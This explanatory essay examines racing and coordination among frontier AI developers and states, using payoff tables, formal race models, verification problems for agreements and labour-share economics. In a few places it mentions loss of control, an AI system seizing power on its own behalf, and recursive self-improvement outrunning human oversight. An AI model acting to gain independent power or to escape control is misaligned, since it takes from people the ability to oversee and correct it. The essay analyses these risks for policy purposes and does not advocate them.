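# Competition over transformative AI and what coordination would require

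## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies are trying to build it, investors are funding them, and governments want their own side to have it first. If nobody changes their incentives, where does this development lead, and could they do better together? The first question is about "default competitive dynamics", which means what happens when companies, investors and states each follow their own incentives, with no new agreement or institution to restrain them.

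Karnofsky defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Readers tended to imagine something too small, so Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On that chart, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. The definition concerns effects and leaves open what kind of system produces them. Superintelligence is a narrower idea. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work of economic value. Much of the writing on AI races is about superintelligence and assumes that whoever builds it first gains a decisive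 military lead. Those arguments do not necessarily apply to AI that transforms the economy over decades and spreads across borders as it does so.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, regardless of the state of safety. Pacing means limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not halt training. Under pacing, companies take the time to safeguard their models and align them (get them to do what people intend), and outside evaluators confirm the result.

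### Three incentives to go faster

Investors in frontier AI expect a return. Developers need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which they train and run models, and they must commit to paying for it before they know what it will earn. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, shows the scale of these commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand and a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A company in that position needs revenue to keep growing fast, however sincerely its managers worry about speed. Anthropic does profess to worry, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it warned investors of "catastrophic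 or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

States want security. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which the Secretary told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy requires suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and the department made this a primary criterion for buying models. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy covering warships and Marine Corps units makes the same trade-off.

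Developers also want to deploy before their rivals do, and the deployment that matters most may be inside the company. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. A developer that uses a strong model for its own research early gets the next model sooner. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" in this way as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that the same process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Prospectuses list hazards partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning about rivals is weaker evidence of motive than the compute contracts are. Still, the two statements are compatible, because a company can think speed is dangerous and see no way to slow down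 alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not pace itself unless the rest of the industry does.

### Race or pace: a worked example

The table below models that predicament with two developers, A and B, who each choose to pace or to race. The payoffs are invented, higher is better, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

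If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone.

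A does better by racing even if it fully trusts B to pace. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. Pacing is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so racing is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*. To make pacing the better choice, the payoffs have to change, and the usual proposal is a penalty for racing. A fine of more than one point is enough if it is imposed every time. If the authorities catch only one racer in four, the fine has to exceed four points. Enforcement therefore depends on verification, which means checking that the parties are keeping an agreement, using methods they do not have to take on trust.

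Now lower one payoff. Racing against a rival who paces brings 2 instead of 4.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to pace if B paces (3 against 2) but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0), so both pacing and both racing are equilibria. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each party prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will show restraint too. If *p* is the chance that B paces, pacing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A paces when it thinks *p* is greater than one half. No fine is necessary, but verification still matters because it can give each party confidence that the other will pace.

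How confident each party must be that the other will hold back depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone racer, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for a state that holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it believes the chance that the other will do the same is more than one in nine. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, though the reverse is not true.

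The argument then depends on why the payoff for racing alone should be 2 and not 4. Katzke and Futerman's reasons are that a race could start a war, produce a system nobody controls, or upset the winner's own political order. Suppose a lone racer faces a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that it values at −16. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, the figure in the second table. The catastrophe would also strike the rival, so strictly the payoffs in the other cells should fall too. If any racing exposes both sides to the same risk, a mutual race is worth −0.7 to each and pacing alone is worth −1.6, and the game is still one of assurance.

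Critics of restraint think the real payoffs look like those in the first table. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They reply that the game changes once states consider losing control bad enough relative to the advantage of winning, though they concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium. Governments' beliefs matter more here than the facts. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. If the second estimate fell to 5%, that comparison alone would lead it to hold off, without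 any threat.

The same parties may be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Repetition can also make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, because the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity reward restraint. Competition between successive model releases is repeated in this way, but a contest that somebody wins for good leaves no later round in which to retaliate. Formal race models add unequal players, uncertain leads and many stages; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, draws on economists' older work on patent races.

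### Two ways for it to go badly

People who worry about default competitive dynamics fear two different outcomes. One is power concentration, in which a small group gains economic, political or military control that others can no longer check. The group might be a company, a faction within a government or a state, and some writers include an AI system acting on its own behalf. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. On their account, this makes a coup easier, so a democracy that wins the race could still lose its democratic government.

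In the other ending, nobody takes over, but competition wears away the things people value because whoever keeps them falls behind. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) was an early popular statement of this fear. It describes a "multipolar trap", in which competitors pursuing some goal discover that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the others drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing sacrificed is gone. In his example, rats on a crowded island give up making art because any group that continues loses food to groups that only forage. Alexander argues that the world is not already like this partly because of spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need for firms to satisfy customers and workers to survive. AI could weaken the last of these restraints,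 because a firm whose machines do all the work no longer has to keep workers content.

Alexander's picture assumes very intense competition among very selfish actors. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that making people 95% selfish rather than completely selfish is nearly enough for niceness to prevail. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an economy of many small decisions, but less so for a contest in which one reckless developer can endanger everyone or force the others to move faster.

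A remedy for one of these outcomes may worsen the other. Alexander notes that a central authority can end a destructive competition, but everyone then has to live under that authority. In AI, for example, a licensing regime that allows only three developers to build frontier models would make an agreement easier to reach and check, but it would also leave those three organisations with most of the power. Releasing strong models to everyone would weaken any would-be monopolist, but an agreement would then need restraint from many more parties.

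### Levels of coordination and the main positions

Coordination can occur within one company, across the industry, through domestic law or by international agreement. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues already treated governments and private developers as separate problems in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper of a 2018 workshop. The proposals of autumn 2026 include an example at each of these four levels.

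- **One company.** Anthropic committed itself to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and processes. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company can do this much without its rivals; slowing down is another matter.
- **The industry.** At the end of September six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Agreements to limit speed go further, and Amodei accepts that some of them are legally difficult without government support.
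- **Domestic law.** In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A statute binds firms that would never volunteer, but only those within its reach.
- **International agreement.** This level covers rivals abroad and depends most on verification. Compute is a natural thing to check, since chips and data centres are physical objects. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, so a treaty could in principle set a limit as a number of FLOP.

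Views on whether to use any of these levels fall into three broad camps, which overlap. One wants to restrain competition. Its members range from Amodei, who wants slower progress, to the signatories of a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, who asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Members of this camp do not all trust one another. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share and investors' money invites the worst outcomes, but objects to leaving the remedy to industry leaders, especially Amodei, whose company is ahead. If the leading company helps write the rules on how fast AI can advance, those rules could well preserve its lead.

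Another camp trusts competition. The White House belongs to it, at least judging by the terms it offered the six firms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up those terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The better argument for this view is that rivalry can reward safety. Amodei, who also thinks the race to the bottom is real, says some recruits chose Anthropic for a responsible practice and explained this to the companies they turned down, which then took much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It presumably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and much of what matters in training is hidden from them.

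The remaining camp wants to win first and set terms later. Its members argue that if a hostile state would use transformative AI to dominate others, any decent agreement requires having a lead first. The Department of War's strategy follows this view almost without qualification. Amodei's position is mixed. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports him arguing in January that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In November he rejected a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Katzke and Futerman object that a secure lead may not be possible, because rivals will keep up if they can steal the leader's work, and if they can't, they will have a reason to attack before they believe the lead becomes decisive.

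## Game-theoretic models of AI races

The tables above use assumed payoffs, whereas formal race models derive payoffs from how much speed a developer gives up for safety, what the winner gets, and who suffers if the winner's system goes wrong. The models give different results on whether self-interested rivals can hold back, in large part because they use different assumptions about what a rival does when one party slows down.

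### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels do not affect this risk.

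A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are so close in ability that a small difference in recklessness decides the race.

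Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*), which falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

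If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. Its payoff is about *s* − Δ if it wins this way and *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The leader takes just enough risk to make the runner-up indifferent between the two, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. Below that point, the leader takes more risk as its lead narrows.

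The table applies these formulas to μ = 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

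The model makes racing more likely by having every team choose only once, so no team can see a rival hold back and respond in kind. But the cap on *e* makes racing less likely, because it excludes teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.

### Pacing along a moving threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models rivals that respond to each other. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability *A* is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot occur while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, the chance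 per unit of time that it strikes, given that it has not struck yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit flow is exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ is its rival's. Profit rises with the firm's own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same pace. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

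Suppose that α = 0.4, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, all as annual rates, and that the hazard is the same λ at any height above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold, each with a profit flow of 1. If both pace forever, profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.1 with no risk, and the present value of each firm's profits is 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If both race forever, profits grow at 0.2 but the hazard adds λ to the discount rate, so the expected present value is 1/(0.1 + λ). This is 6.7 if λ is 0.05 and 4 if λ is 0.15. Both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing when λ exceeds 0.1.

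Preferring an outcome does not make it stable. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at equilibria in which each firm reacts only to the current capabilities and the threshold. They compare two patterns of play. In one, both firms race whatever happens. In the other, a leader close enough to the threshold waits while the follower catches up, and then both pace. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on two cutoffs for the hazard:

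- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.1 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.2, both are equilibria.
- Above 0.2, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

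The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less profit by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. A firm that drops from speed 1 to speed *g* gives up half a unit of capability a year and loses α in profit on each unit it gives up. If its rival races on, the firm's profits grow 0.5α = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year more slowly. If the rival slows down too, the firm gains β for each unit the rival gives up, so its profits grow only 0.5(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year more slowly. A hazard of 0.15 therefore justifies slowing down only if the rival does the same.

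At λ = 0.15, both firms can end up racing, for a value of 4 each, though each would have 5 if both paced. A firm that slows to speed *g* while a level rival races on is no safer, because the rival now sets the frontier. It faces the same hazard with a worsening market position, and its prospects are worth only 2.2. This is an assurance game, like the second table in the previous section, except that here the payoffs are derived from profits and risk. A firm slightly ahead at the threshold controls whether the frontier crosses into danger for as long as its lead lasts. When λ is above 0.2, that safety is worth more to the firm than its lead, even against a rival that never slows.

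Firms that remember each other's past choices can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible in the middle region because mutual racing is an equilibrium there. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing or leave the balance unchanged. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

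This is a serious argument that self-interest alone can sustain restraint, without a regulator or treaty, but it has practical limits. Suppose the firms are tied and already above the threshold when they consider pausing. At λ = 0.15, waiting for safety to catch up is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a year. If it would take longer, both firms gain more by continuing to race, so firms that delay the decision to pause may never do so.

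The firms also count only the profits they would lose in a disaster. In the example, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium when the hazard is 9% a year, and ten years of racing at that rate would bring a 59% chance of disaster. The figures are invented, but any profit-maximising firm weighs the hazard against its own growth, so it can accept a risk that the public would not if growth is profitable enough. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took losses to society into account.

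### What rivals know about each other

Developers use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which a firm's capability becomes visible, and starts to generate profit and risk, only after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen for *L* years and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts.

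In the worked example with λ = 0.15, this kind of cheating is worth 6.67 − 2.67*e*^(−0.15*L*), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. That exceeds 5, the value of pacing, once the lag is longer than about 3.1 years. At λ = 0.11 the firms have less to lose from a race, and the longest lag that pacing can survive falls to about six months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. The paper suggests using an embedded evaluator, such as the research group METR, to shorten the lag. It assumes that a model creates risk only on deployment, but a model that does a developer's own research could be dangerous long before any customer sees it.

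Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in this model, yet Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities is the safest condition, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, a team learns how strong its rivals are before it makes a single, final choice. It learns only whether the race is close, and a close race tempts it to cut corners. It never sees a rival hold back, so it cannot reward restraint or punish a breach. In the newer model, a firm watches its rival's progress over time and can change its own speed in response, so each firm is deterred from cheating because it knows its rival will see.

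Inspection supports restraint when it confirms that a rival is keeping to the agreed pace, but may undermine it by revealing that the rival is two weeks behind. Inspectors can't easily check a developer's speed without also learning how capable it is, because the obvious method is to measure its capabilities repeatedly. An agreement could ask evaluators to certify that each party is within a limit without publishing who is ahead.

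*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model that separates the effects of seeing a rival from those of trusting it. The model assumes that stopping is irreversible and that danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the risk ends if both firms stop. A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the hazard. Suppose progress raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3, and the chance to take market share from an equally advanced rival adds another 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms were not competing for market share, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after 1.0 units of time. Because they are competing, they may continue until it reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units.

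Two racing firms stop before disaster if each can see immediately when the other stops. Stopping is then safe because a firm knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm takes too long to find out that the other has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster occurs.

Trust matters as well, because each firm may suspect that the other is a reckless type that would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a setting where each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and a race to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop.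 If both firms try to stop second, early stopping breaks down, and only even faster detection restores it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real people behave this way.

The heads of two leading companies have at least described their preferences in these terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

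### More than two developers

The frontier has more than two developers, and adding players mostly makes the problem worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

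Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the same cutoff. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because a firm with more computing power can move quickly and still take precautions. In a crowded market, they can make it less safe. A tax on compute could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer path should lead its competitors to slow down too.

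The size of that response matters a great deal to a company thinking of going first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects it to be modest. In Gan's model, laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

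Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, three laboratories would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, but not limiting its speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. The accord that six firms signed with President Trump in September does not slow the race in this model because it does not limit speed either.

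Gan also tries to separate two motives for racing. A laboratory ignores most of the harm that its speed does to others, and it wants to reach the prize first. Removing the contest for the prize before the other motive closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the figure is 65%, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%. Sharing the prize might therefore do as much for safety as making developers pay for the danger they cause. But these percentages are weak evidence about the real industry, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever value made three laboratories choose the speed that the scenario assumed. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value produces that speed.

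One result of the model conflicts with the usual advice to limit access to strong AI models. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they reach foreign rivals.

Competition can also discourage firms from entering a market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage causes firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also learn from a rival's experiments without running the risks itself, and if several firms wait for someone else to go first, too few enter. This second effect weakens any general claim that competition makes firms rush, though it probably applies best to products whose failures are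 local enough for other firms to observe and survive.

### Rivalry between states

In several models, a catastrophe can be far worse for a state than losing the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states compete for superintelligence. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses takes enough care to remove the risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, each state loses *C*, which can be much greater than 1.

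Suppose that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and that they are fairly certain superintelligence is possible. The paper's formulas give a state that races against a pausing rival an 82% chance of winning. Against that rival, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Against a racing rival, pausing is better only once *C* exceeds about 8.9. Both states therefore race when *C* is below 1.6, and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between these values, each state does better by matching the other's choice. This is an assurance game, which corresponds to Katzke and Futerman's view of the race.

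A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With *W* = 0.7, the two figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, then for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise. Roussel and colleagues point out that their results agree with a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who study rivals with incomplete information about each other's capabilities. Both find that near-equality is the most dangerous position and that a smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier.

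The model's "moratorium" is more attractive to states than a real one would be. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, with a perfectly safe superintelligence. Neither state could win during a real moratorium, so agreeing to one would mean giving up more than these thresholds imply. The model also assumes that the states choose only once and agree on the value of *C*.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. Two states have AGI within reach, and each decides whether to deploy it first. With probability π the system is safe and the leader collects its value *V*. With probability 1 − π it is not, and both states lose *D*. Deployment costs *I*. If the follower gets no share of the value, the payoffs are:

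- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A state prefers to lead when the first is larger. The disaster term appears in both and cancels, so the condition becomes *V* > *I*/π. With π = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, a state deploys once the system is worth more than 12.5, although the expected payoff from deployment is negative until the system is worth 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper value to 512.5 and does not change the lower one, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

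The cancellation follows from Tan's assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system, so restraint never prevents a disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can expect the other to pause too, which lowers the risk. Tan draws a similar contrast with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while Tan's choose when it is nearly over. Both results can hold for the same pair of states at different times, which is a reason to reach agreement early. Sharing the prize would help even late in the race, because Tan's threshold for deployment rises without limit as the follower's share approaches one half.

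*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also focuses mainly on whether a rival's choice depends on one's own. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and objects that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If that is right, a state that compares its payoffs while holding the rival's move fixed will overestimate what it gains by racing.

Even a successful agreement between states may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both states keep adding compute. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later a state secretly breaks out, the more chips it has and the faster it reaches the frozen frontier. If compute doubles every six months, the rate in Gan's model, a state that cheats after two years has sixteen times as much compute as at the start. Inspectors must therefore detect a breach faster as the pause goes on, or the parties must limit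 chips as well as training. Threatening to sabotage a breakout is another way to change the payoffs. According to the same paper, when the follower keeps racing, safety limits that reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe can raise the chance for the world as a whole.

### When the parties disagree about the risk

Most of these models give both sides the same estimate of the danger, but real developers and governments differ widely. Suppose that in the worked example one firm puts the hazard at 0.05 and the other at 0.15. The optimist values a mutual race at 6.7 and mutual pacing at 5, so it races. The pessimist would much rather both firms paced, but against a rival that races it expects 4 from racing and 2.2 from pacing, so it races too. The optimist's low estimate is thus enough to make both firms race, and adding developers makes it more likely that at least one is optimistic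 enough to start a race.

One possible remedy is to raise the estimates, which Roussel and colleagues believe is already happening. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 safety summit in Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence that concern about loss of control has spread, but it shows little about how governments weigh that concern against military advantage, and the Department of War's strategy put speed first.

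A higher estimate of the danger can also speed up the race if each side thinks the danger comes from the other's carelessness. In Tan's model, a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, the "saviour premium", which equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, and *D* = 1,000, the premium is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the system were commercially worthless. Its rival may also think its own system is the safer one. The state that fears catastrophe most then has the strongest reason to hurry, and Tan thinks Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all justified their companies' speed this way.

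Inspectors who count chips can check what a rival is doing, but they cannot settle this kind of dispute over how dangerous its system is. Joint testing of each side's models would address that question more directly. If the tests showed that both sides' precautions were about equally good or bad, the saviour premium would shrink towards zero, but the harm from a catastrophe would still be a reason for a mutual pause.

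## Economic models of who would own the gains

In race models, one side wins a prize, which is represented by a number. Most people are not in the race, and their gains from transformative AI depend on how the income from it is divided between workers and owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and chips). That division depends largely on how easily machines can replace people.

### When more capital shrinks labour's share

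Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function, *Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is the weight on capital. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by σ%. When each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is *aK*^ρ/(*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ), and labour gets the rest.

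With *a* = 0.4 and one unit of each input, capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%, close to the historical split. Suppose capital per worker then rises 100-fold. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and *K*^ρ = 10, so capital's share rises to 4/4.6, or 87%. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and *K*^ρ = 0.01, so its share falls to 0.004/0.604, or 0.7%.

| Elasticity σ | Capital's share | Output per worker | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
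|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | down 99.97% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | down 94% |
| 2 | 87% | 21 times | 4.6 times | down 54% |

When σ is below 1, capital and labour are complements. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so their return falls faster than their number rises. When σ is above 1, machines can replace people well enough to stay useful as their number grows. Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. But the exercise only adds more machines of the same kind. AI also changes which jobs machines can do, and that can reduce wages.

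### Automation against accumulation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. An automation frontier moves up the ranking. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, and only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

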